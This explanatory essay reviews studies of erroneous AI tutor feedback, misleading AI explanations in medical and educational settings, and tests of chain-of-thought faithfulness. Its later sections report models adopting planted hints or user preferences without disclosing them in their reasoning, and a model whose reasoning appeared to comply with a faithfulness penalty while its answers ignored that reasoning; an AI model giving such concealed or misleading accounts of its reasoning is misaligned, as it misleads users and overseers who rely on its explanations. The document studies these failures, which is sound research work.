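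Feedback can also miss the main problem. Knight and colleagues describe a job application with perfect grammar but a far too informal tone. A model that checks only grammar would rate it as fine. If a model instead corrects every small slip, the learner cannot tell which corrections matter. Teachers may overlook these failures too, because each comment can be reasonable on its own.

### Learners who could report errors for money

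In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners notice a chatbot's errors. They programmed an introductory statistics chatbot to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook or the internet. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it.

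Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the university where Li works. When participants encountered errors, they averaged 25 to 30% accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Participants' accuracy would probably not have fallen by half if many of them had noticed an error without reporting it, though some may have. The study's quasi-experimental design is a better reason for caution, because the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors they saw. Those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

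Participants gave two main reasons for not checking. Some compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew and looked no further if the two agreed. This works for people who know the subject, but beginners who know little or are mistaken will find few conflicts. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a new topic. Li also points to the chatbot's eloquent and confident style as a reason. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

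The errors did not affect everyone equally. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Participants with less knowledge of the subject and female participants suffered larger drops in accuracy. Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time and introduce them later, for example when the class is preparing for a test. (In a follow-up, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried shorter replies and constant expressions of uncertainty, with mixed results.)

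### A mathematics tutor that was always wrong

A randomised experiment from the same year seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 learners to four groups to work on 12 mathematics problems. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, depending on the group.

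Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved significantly and gained more than those with no feedback, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Learners whose feedback was wrong half of the time did not improve significantly.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed something was wrong and thought harder about the problems. Those learners did spend more time and report more confusion than the group without feedback, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Learners who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising bad feedback. But the researchers used the same questions before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from working longer on those questions.

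I'd be a mistake to take this as reassurance about real tutors.

None of the groups had a tutor that was usually right, as the tutors in Munich and in Liu's study were. Learners, at least those who know some mathematics, soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, but they have little reason to suspect one that is wrong once in ten or fifteen replies. The result for the half-wrong group also suggests that a mixture of good and bad feedback may be harder to learn from than feedback that is obviously bad.

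### Medical students given misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of them saw no explanations, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations and a third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and argued for a wrong conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these figures:

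| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations more than halved students' accuracy, while correct ones made no significant difference. Both kinds raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so low confidence was no longer a sign that they had made a mistake.

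The questions were probably too hard for these students. If each had five options, guessing would get 20% of answers right, and a quarter of the wrong answers would fall on any given wrong option. The group without explanations came very close to both figures. The trial is therefore better evidence about students who have almost no knowledge to check an explanation against than about students who partly know the answer.

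It is also puzzling that students given correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time, while students given misleading ones chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time. These figures would probably be closer if both kinds of explanation had pointed to an answer equally clearly. Perhaps the correct explanations were less explicit about which option to choose, in which case the trial overstates how much more bad explanations harm students than good ones help them.

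Other studies have found that AI can help medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a model's support diagnosed cases more accurately than students without it, and more accurately than the model alone. They must therefore have rejected some of the model's mistakes or added something of their own. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), students benefited most where their own diagnoses had been weakest, but they did not appear to distinguish reliably between the AI's helpful and harmful influence.

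The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Teng's trial with a study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students who used AI on clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision by experienced clinicians and the chance to work actively through real cases may explain why the two studies' results differ. That is plausible, since supervisors have knowledge that students lack. But Xin's study relied on students' self-reports and did not measure whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

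### Do correct explanations help, and why do students like them?

Teng's trial raises the question of how much a student gains even from a sound explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) studied this with 400 adults learning to turn word problems into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

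The researchers admitted only people who had failed a similar problem at the start. Participants tried three practice problems and, after each attempt, received one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random:

- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a diagram and a general explanation, which Gemini 3.5 Flash had written in advance
- the same material, with an added explanation of the participant's own error if they had made one
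- a chat in which Gemini 3.5 Flash asked guiding questions until the participant found the equation or ran out of turns

Then everyone took a test. The researchers found no reliable difference between explaining the correct answer and only showing it, though they had predicted that explaining would teach more. Explanations tailored to the participant's own error did no better than general ones. Participants still rated the feedback as more effective, and felt better prepared for the test, when it included explanations or guiding questions.

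These comparisons combine the guided chat with the two kinds of written explanation, but the reported statistics are enough to separate them roughly. Participants who got written explanations rated their feedback about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who saw only the answer. On the skills they had practised, they scored only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and Asher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more elaborate feedback usually worked better than the correct answer alone. They suggest that beginners may not know enough to use an explanation.

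Students may value explanations because they feel that they understand, whether or not they do. Teng's students became more confident with explanations of either kind, and Asher's participants felt better prepared without doing reliably better. In Munich, 93% of the students who answered a survey question about GPT-4's feedback called it rather or very useful. They may have been right, since most of it was correct and students in so large a course would otherwise have received no individual feedback. But the rating is weak evidence of whether they noticed the errors.

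Students may also like having an explanation available more than they like studying it. Asher's participants averaged 6.8 minutes on the practice session whether or not they saw a general explanation along with the answer, so unless they saved time elsewhere, they spent little time reading it. The Munich students could ask GPT-4 follow-up questions about its feedback but very rarely did. In a trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo that Asher and colleagues describe, the typical student used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors.

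Explanations can be valuable in ways that a test score would not measure. A student who has lost marks may want to know why, and an explanation can make the mark seem less arbitrary. But this benefit depends on the explanation being correct, and a student who is satisfied by a plausible one has little reason to check it.

Participants who used the guided chat scored 9 percentage points higher on the skills they had practised than those given written explanations, but the difference was only just statistically significant and did not extend to the other test questions. The chat users also rated the feedback more highly and found the session less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long.

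With guidance, participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors themselves. Having to produce each step might also help learners catch a tutor's mistakes, because they could compare the tutor's working with their own. Asher's experiment could not show this because the researchers gave the tutor the correct equation for every problem.

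## What does wrong reasoning cost when the answer is right?

Someone who follows a right answer makes the right decision, even if the reasons given for it are wrong. The wrong reasons can still do harm if people reject the answer because of them, repeat them to someone else or apply them to a new case.

### Right answers with false reasons

A question from Spain's medical residency exam describes an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen, or "clubbed", and asks for the most plausible cause. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B correctly answered lung cancer. It rejected another option, pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), because fibrosis is "not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. A better reason for rejecting it, given in a physician's commentary, is that the other conditions don't cause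 clubbing so suddenly.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct answers with unsound reasoning in four open-weight models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. The models had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model, they rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. Their confidence was no lower in those answers, so a hospital couldn't use it to filter them out.

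These rates are rough because each model gave only 60 to 79 usable correct answers and another language model graded the reasons. No physician checked its grades, and it sometimes marked sound reasons as wrong. Stronger models probably do better. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 usually gave high-quality reasoning for its correct answers on an orthopaedic exam, although it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of clinical reasoning, ranging from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst, but these figures include both right and wrong answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), by contrast, reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers from three small models on general benchmarks.

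### An experiment with buildings

To test how such reasons affect people, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025, *Don't Be Fooled*) ran a separate experiment from the one with radiologists. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a short description of each style and classified six photographs alone. They then classified 12 more with one of four kinds of help, assigned at random, and after that another six alone.

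One group got no AI help. The other three saw GPT-4o's classifications, and the researchers had checked that these were all correct. One of these groups saw only the classification, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations attributed features of another style to the building, and the researchers chose features that participants couldn't rule out by looking at the photograph.

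At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help received | Accuracy before | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | about 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | about 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
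| Advice with incorrect explanations | about 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The first column of figures follows from the improvements that the researchers report.)

The advice was always right, so participants made a mistake only when they rejected it. They rejected 14.0% of the advice when the explanations were incorrect and 7.5% when they were correct, a statistically significant difference. But they also rejected 12.1% when there was no explanation, which is not significantly different from 14.0%. The experiment shows that wrong explanations are worse than right ones, but it doesn't show that they are worse than giving no explanation.

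The group that had seen incorrect explanations later scored 9.2 points lower when working alone than the group that had seen correct ones, or about half a photograph out of six. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.043), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made (p = 0.085).

In the preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), the researchers relied on the uncorrected figure for this result and wrote that the data supported their hypothesis that incorrect explanations leave people less able to do the task. In the published version, they rely on the corrected figure and write that the data do not support the hypothesis, but the abstract still describes participants' ability as impaired.

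Another reason to doubt the later gap is that the group with correct explanations was already about 7 points ahead before anyone saw the AI's advice. From the first test to the last, that group improved by 13.7 points and the group with incorrect explanations by 11.2, a difference that is far from significant.

When the help ended, accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the group that had seen incorrect explanations and by 22.5 points in the group that had seen none. Spitzer and colleagues also point to the first fall, but because the two are so similar, most of it probably came from losing the correct advice.

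People given wrong explanations still did 12 points better afterwards than people who had never had AI help. The difference was significant in a regression (p = 0.025), but not quite in a comparison of how much each group improved (p = 0.061). The people given wrong explanations had also seen the right labels on 12 photographs, and presumably learned something from those.

The descriptions provide better evidence of lasting harm. Participants who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the advice, though the two groups classified buildings about equally well. Their descriptions were not significantly different in quality from those of participants who had seen correct explanations. So wrong explanations may harm people's understanding of why an answer is right more than their ability to give it, and a test of answers alone would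 miss this.

The experiment took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so it doesn't show whether they would have remembered the false features a month later. Also, every explanation in the incorrect group was wrong, which is unlikely with a real system.

### When explanations are partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanations with different degrees of error. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. A highlight on each graph was meant to show which part the AI had used. Depending on the group, it overlapped with the part actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The highlights below 100% misreported what the AI had used, so strictly they were unfaithful rather than unsound.

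Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The result for 85% was inconclusive, so people may tolerate small errors in an explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish how small. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

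### Costs in a clinic

Suppose a trainee doctor asks MedGemma about the ex-smoker and picks up from its reasoning the false claim that fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing. The ex-smoker gets the right tests, but the next patient with clubbed fingers has fibrosis, and the trainee discounts that diagnosis. An experienced lung specialist would probably notice the error in the reasoning.

This harm is an inference, but some evidence supports part of it. Spitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people working on a medical diagnosis task adopted an AI's pattern of errors. That AI gave wrong advice, though, and people might be less likely to adopt a false reason that they didn't need to act on.

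Experience would not necessarily correct the trainee. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, found that explanations were associated with better joint human–AI results when people learned the outcomes of their decisions, and with worse results when they didn't. But when the answer is right and only the reason is wrong, learning the outcome if anything makes matters worse. The ex-smoker does have cancer, which seems to confirm everything the model wrote. The false rule causes trouble only with a later patient, and by then the trainee may not connect the mistake with the model.

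The trainee may also copy the model's false reasoning into the patient's notes, where nobody has much cause to fix it as long as the diagnosis proves right. A doctor who reopens the case a year later may read that the clubbing counted against fibrosis and not look for fibrosis. If the case goes to an inquiry, the file will contain a false justification for the trainee's correct decision.

After a handover, a colleague also uses the reasons for a plan to decide when to change it. Suppose a model correctly advises continuing an antibiotic but gives the patient's fever as the reason, when the real reason is a bone infection that needs weeks of treatment. The fever settles overnight, and the colleague who has taken over stops the drug. The advice was right when the model gave it, and the colleague acted sensibly on the stated reason. The harms described here for records and handovers are inferred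 from how clinicians use them, not from studies that observed such harms.

There is direct evidence that people reject sound advice because its reasons look wrong. For two of the three explanation formats, the radiologists in the experiment followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong, but this did not happen with the third format, chain of thought. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also tested this, with 85 doctors and medical students who each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with a heat map marking the areas that had influenced the AI, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was.

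Compared with no explanation, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points when poor ones came with right advice or good ones came with wrong advice. This figure combines both cases, so it doesn't only reflect participants rejecting right advice. Written explanations showed no such effect. When the advice was right and the explanation poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because they were more willing to agree with poor text. Some of the study's effects are no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

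In this case, not noticing a bad explanation helped. A doctor who overlooks a false reason will at least accept the right advice, but may also remember the reason. If the doctor notices that the reason is false, they won't learn anything false but may reject the advice. Rejecting it is reasonable, since poor reasons are often a sign of a wrong answer. In Kayser's study, poor heat maps helped participants catch the AI's mistakes.

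Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both reactions in 800 people, though on moral judgements rather than medical ones. Each person saw a scene, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, and its reasoning, in which the researchers had sometimes planted an error. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the label that human annotators had given. These are the results for correct verdicts:

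| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Missing step | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |

Flawed reasoning made participants agree less with correct verdicts. Yet 45% of them did not report a contradiction, and 69% did not report a missing step.

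Participants seem to have been less inclined to report a problem when they agreed with the verdict, whether or not there was one. When the verdict was wrong, they reported more of the planted errors, including 82% of the contradictions, but they also reported errors in 27% of the cases that had none, compared with 4% when the verdict was right. For contradictions, the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate was similar, at 55 points with wrong verdicts and 51 with right ones, so these results don't show that a right answer makes people worse at spotting bad reasoning.

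### Costs in education

A student who learns a misconception from the reasoning behind a right answer can get the next exercise wrong. Someone who learned from GPT-4's holiday-spending feedback in Munich to count each child separately would get the right answer for a family with one child but the wrong answer for a family with three.

Researchers have observed parts of this process. Tutors give such explanations, and learners often fail to notice the errors. In Spitzer's experiment, people who had seen wrong explanations described the subject less well than those who had seen none. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* raises the same concern about trainee surgeons, who might absorb false claims from GPT-5's invented references, but the study tested only the model, not trainees.

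Marking raises a different problem. Suppose a model gives a lab report 12 out of 20, as an experienced examiner would, but comments that the student left out the control condition. The student shows the teacher that it is on page two. The teacher now has no valid reason for a fair mark, and must either mark the report again or raise a mark that was already right. The student also doesn't learn what was actually wrong with the report. This harm is inferred, but it follows fairly directly when a comment is false and a student challenges it.

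A wrong explanation can also lead a student to abandon a correct method. Suppose a student finds 15% of 80 by taking 10%, which is 8, and adding half of that to get 12. A tutor confirms the answer but writes that the method only works for round numbers and that the student should always multiply by 0.15. The student then gives up a method that works for any number and is easier to do in their head. GPT-4 made roughly this kind of error in Munich when it objected to tables that students had used correctly. Whether any of those students changed what they did is unknown, so this harm is also inferred. It would probably affect unsure students most, because they have the least reason to trust their own working over the tutor's.

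### A worked example

When the answer is right, the harm from wrong reasoning depends largely on how often people reuse that reasoning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 95% of them are correct, and 10% of the correct ones have unsound reasons. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

Wrong answers: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Right answers with unsound reasons: 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95

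An accuracy test would reveal the 50 and miss the 95. Suppose users accept half of the wrong answers, which leads to 25 wrong decisions. Suppose also that users adopt 40% of the unsound reasons as rules, and that a rule leads to a wrong decision in 25% of the new cases where someone applies it. If people apply each adopted rule to *n* new cases, the expected number of further wrong decisions is:

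95 × 0.40 × 0.25 × n = 9.5n

| New cases per adopted rule | Wrong decisions from reused reasons | Wrong decisions from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 95 | 25 |

If nobody reuses the unsound reasons given for the 95 right answers, their only harm is that users may reject some of those answers. If the difference between right and wrong explanations in Spitzer's experiment applied here, users would reject about six more than if the reasons were sound. From the third reuse onwards, the unsound reasons cause more wrong decisions than the wrong answers do. The expected harm is each count multiplied by the average harm of a wrong decision, which may differ between the two columns. People could also reuse the reasons given for the 50 wrong answers, which this comparison leaves out.

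People reuse the rule until someone corrects it. If the chance of correction after each use is one in five, they apply the rule five times on average, which gives 47.5 wrong decisions. If the chance is one in two, they apply it twice on average, which gives 19.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If users adopted only 10% of the unsound reasons, and following the rules produced wrong decisions in only 5% of new cases, it would take more than 50 reuses to match the harm from wrong answers. If 38% of the correct answers had unsound reasons, the highest rate Fernandez-de-Retana's team measured, each reuse would cause about 36 wrong decisions instead of 9.5.

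Some users reuse a model's reasoning far more than others. A patient who asks whether a rash needs a doctor tonight may never use the reasoning again, so for that patient almost all that matters is whether the answer is right. A medical student who learns a rule from a model may apply it for years. A teacher who uses a model's false explanation in a lesson passes it to 30 students, each of whom may apply it to new problems.

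## How do researchers test whether reasoning and answer belong together?

Doctors and students often miss wrong reasoning, so researchers have built tests to look for it directly. Some tests check whether the reasoning and the answer fit together. Others, called perturbation tests, change the question or the reasoning.

In the triangle problem, a reader can spot a perimeter that doesn't match the sides by checking the model's working, but only an intervention can show that the model copied the right answer from a hint.

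### Planting a hint

The best-known intervention comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Turpin's team put examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers shifted accordingly, but its chain of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

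Later researchers turned this into a score. *CRoS* (2026) uses a version that takes questions a model answers correctly, adds a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer.

Acknowledgement rate = (switched and credited the hint) / (switched to the hinted answer)

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and its reasoning cites the hint as an influence on 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes questions where the hint doesn't change the model's answer, because there is no influence to disclose.

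Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a test of this kind and found that they often failed to mention hints they had used. Anthropic later wrote in its documentation for newer Claude models that such tests had become uninformative because the models hardly used hints any more. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. It reports how an automated system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models. The six kinds of hint included a remark that the user thinks the answer is A and code that seemed to reveal the marking key.

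All 30 models still followed some wrong hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones that Chen's team tested. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, but their reasoning rarely cited the hints as a reason for the answer. The reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier model, had cited them fairly often.

Every model credited hints less often when the hint was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a right hint was counted only on questions the model got wrong without it, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try even without a hint. Dropping those questions reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for anyone who checks reasoning only after a mistake, because the least complete explanations accompany right answers.

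The newest models in the experiment show only a summary of their reasoning, so GPT-5.6 may have credited hints in text that the summary left out. This matters to researchers who study the model but makes little difference to a doctor or teacher, who sees only the summary.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in December 2025, the share of responses that mentioned a hint unprompted ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked afterwards, every model in its main table confirmed noticing the hint at least 97% of the time. Both figures are hard to interpret. Several models have exactly 600 responses each, so the totals probably include many that the hint did not affect. And a model asked about a hint can find it by rereading the prompt, whether or not it used the hint to answer.

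### Who decides whether the reasoning credits the hint?

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the reasoning and answer belong together, and the choice of model affects the score. *Lie to Me* reports overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% with one classifier and 82.6% with another. The Redwood experiments had the same problem. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about an 87-year-old woman with diabetes who refuses insulin. In its reasoning, it noted that she was competent and that letting her refuse seemed the straightforward option, but it chose the hinted answer, which was to seek a court-appointed guardian. Two versions of Claude agreed that the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only one concluded that the answer depended on the hint.

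*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, since a short explanation always leaves things out. If a hint leads a model to recheck its arithmetic, for example, the model might report only the arithmetic. But when a hint changes a right answer to a wrong one, an explanation that omits the hint is hard to call complete.

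Hints are also artificial, but unfaithful reasoning occurs without them too. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found it on realistic prompts with no planted bias.

In a clinic or school, the influential detail may well be in a record that the model looks up, not in the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with two opposing sides, along with evidence of which side the user preferred. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup, such as the user's emails, and the wording was the same in both places. They then measured how often a model adopted the preference without stating in its reasoning that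 it was doing so:

Unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those whose reasoning doesn't state the decision

If half of the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Unstated adoption was higher in all 15 models when the evidence came from a lookup, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It was also generally higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails instead of reading a summary.

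The absolute rates are less certain than this comparison. The model had only two sides to choose from, so some answers would have matched the user's preference anyway, although the researchers counted only cases where the model had not picked a side when the evidence was absent. The preferences were also about topics such as politics and ethics, so the experiment doesn't show what models do with a diagnosis in a patient's record.

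### Changing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues kept each question the same and changed the chain of thought in four ways. They worked mainly with one large Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

First, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at that point. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four had no effect on the answer. Second, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The share of the population that owns at least four is therefore 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%, which is the right answer. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using its reasoning.

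The other two changes tested whether the text helps in a way that readers can't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests the phrasing doesn't contain hidden information.

The results of the first two tests varied widely by subject. In this table, a dependence score of 0 means the answer never changed, no matter how early the reasoning stopped or what mistake it contained.

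| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (cut short) | Dependence (mistake added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended least on its reasoning where it performed best without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that it relied on the text when it could not otherwise do the task. They also found that a mid-sized model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did on seven of the eight sets. They concluded that more capable models may reason less faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this conclusion because the finding came from a single family of models.

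The title of that reply also points to a problem with the measure, since an unchanged answer may only show that the question was easy. If a model can already answer that ice melts at 0°C without reasoning, three sentences about melting won't change its answer, but they may still be a fair explanation of why the answer is right. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, and present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

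More recent work suggests that a model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is convincing. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised a model for unfaithful reasoning. The model's written reasoning appeared to comply, but its answers were often causally independent of the content of that reasoning.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, combine reading with measurement. They map which earlier steps each step needs for support, then measure how strongly the model's prediction of each step depends on all the earlier ones. The total dependence, D, has two parts:

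D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ is the dependence on the written steps that support the conclusion, and D₁ is the dependence on anything else written earlier. Their measure of unfaithfulness is D₁/D. In the triangle problem, the perimeter should depend on the 13. If it depended instead on a passing remark that the triangle looked familiar, D₁ would rise. Because the measure takes the question as given, it would not detect a hint planted in the question.

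Across mathematical and multi-step factual questions, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, at least by this measure.

### MATCHA: spoiling the explanation but not the answer

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, alter the question and look for changes that spoil the model's explanation while its answer stays right. In their framework, MATCHA, the model has to answer first and explain afterwards. A program then searches for changes to the question that make this quantity as large as possible:

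L_opt = L_c − λL_a

L_c measures how much the change disturbs the model's predictions for the words of its explanation, and L_a measures how much it disturbs the predictions for the answer. A change scores well if it disturbs the predictions for the explanation but not those for the answer. The factor λ adjusts for the difference in length between the explanation and the answer.

The program can change a question in two ways. It can insert random fragments of text, equal to about a fifth of the question's length, then swap some for fragments that work better, while another model checks that the meaning stays the same. Or it can keep the wording and slightly shift the numbers that represent the question inside the model, which no user could do by typing.

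The test counts only questions that the model first answers correctly. The success rate is the share of these questions where the answer stays right but a judge finds the explanation wrong. The unattackable rate is the share where the answer and explanation both stay right. In the remaining cases, the answer becomes wrong.

In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, for a total of 16. The program added fragments including "unreal", "dw" and "amps-bal", with "amps-bal" placed just before "and Jessica has 2 blue balloons". DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16, but its explanation then counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 9 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18. The explanation contrasted the "given" answer of 16 with its own result of 18, then started checking the question again.

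This counts as a success for MATCHA, because the answer is right and the explanation doesn't support it. But 18 is also a plausible answer, because the altered sentence could mean that Amps-bal and Jessica have 2 balloons each. Human annotators judged that 88% to 98% of sampled altered questions kept their meaning, depending on the dataset, so some of the rest may have become different questions.

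These are the average results on two sets of arithmetic problems and one of general knowledge questions:

| Model | Inserted text: success | Inserted text: unattackable | Internal change: success | Internal change: unattackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 56.1% | 15.2% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 46.0% | 7.1% | 77.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | 11.3% | 38.6% | 5.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 54.1% | 8.8% | 22.3% |
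| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 11.1% | 42.2% | 15.2% | 30.0% |

The results offer little evidence of the "robust answers" in the paper's title. For every model and both kinds of change, the answer became wrong more often than the explanation alone did. With inserted text, Llama-3-8B gave wrong answers to 30.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. For another 13.7%, the answer stayed right but the explanation was wrong, which amounts to about one in five of the questions it still answered correctly.

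The search for damaging fragments also contributed less than one might expect. On the harder arithmetic problems, inserting random fragments into Llama-3-8B's questions succeeded 10.0% of the time, and the full method raised this to 14.7%. The model had originally answered only 16.1% of those 1,319 problems correctly, presumably because it had to answer before doing any working, and 14.7% of those correct answers is about 31 problems.

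GPT-3.5 judged the explanations, and it agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. If the humans were right, it misjudged about one explanation in five, which is higher than any of the average success rates. With inserted text, the program also stopped as soon as the judge called an explanation wrong, so the judge had up to six chances per question to reject a correct explanation. Some of the successes are probably judging errors, but the main results don't include a figure for unaltered questions, which would show how many.

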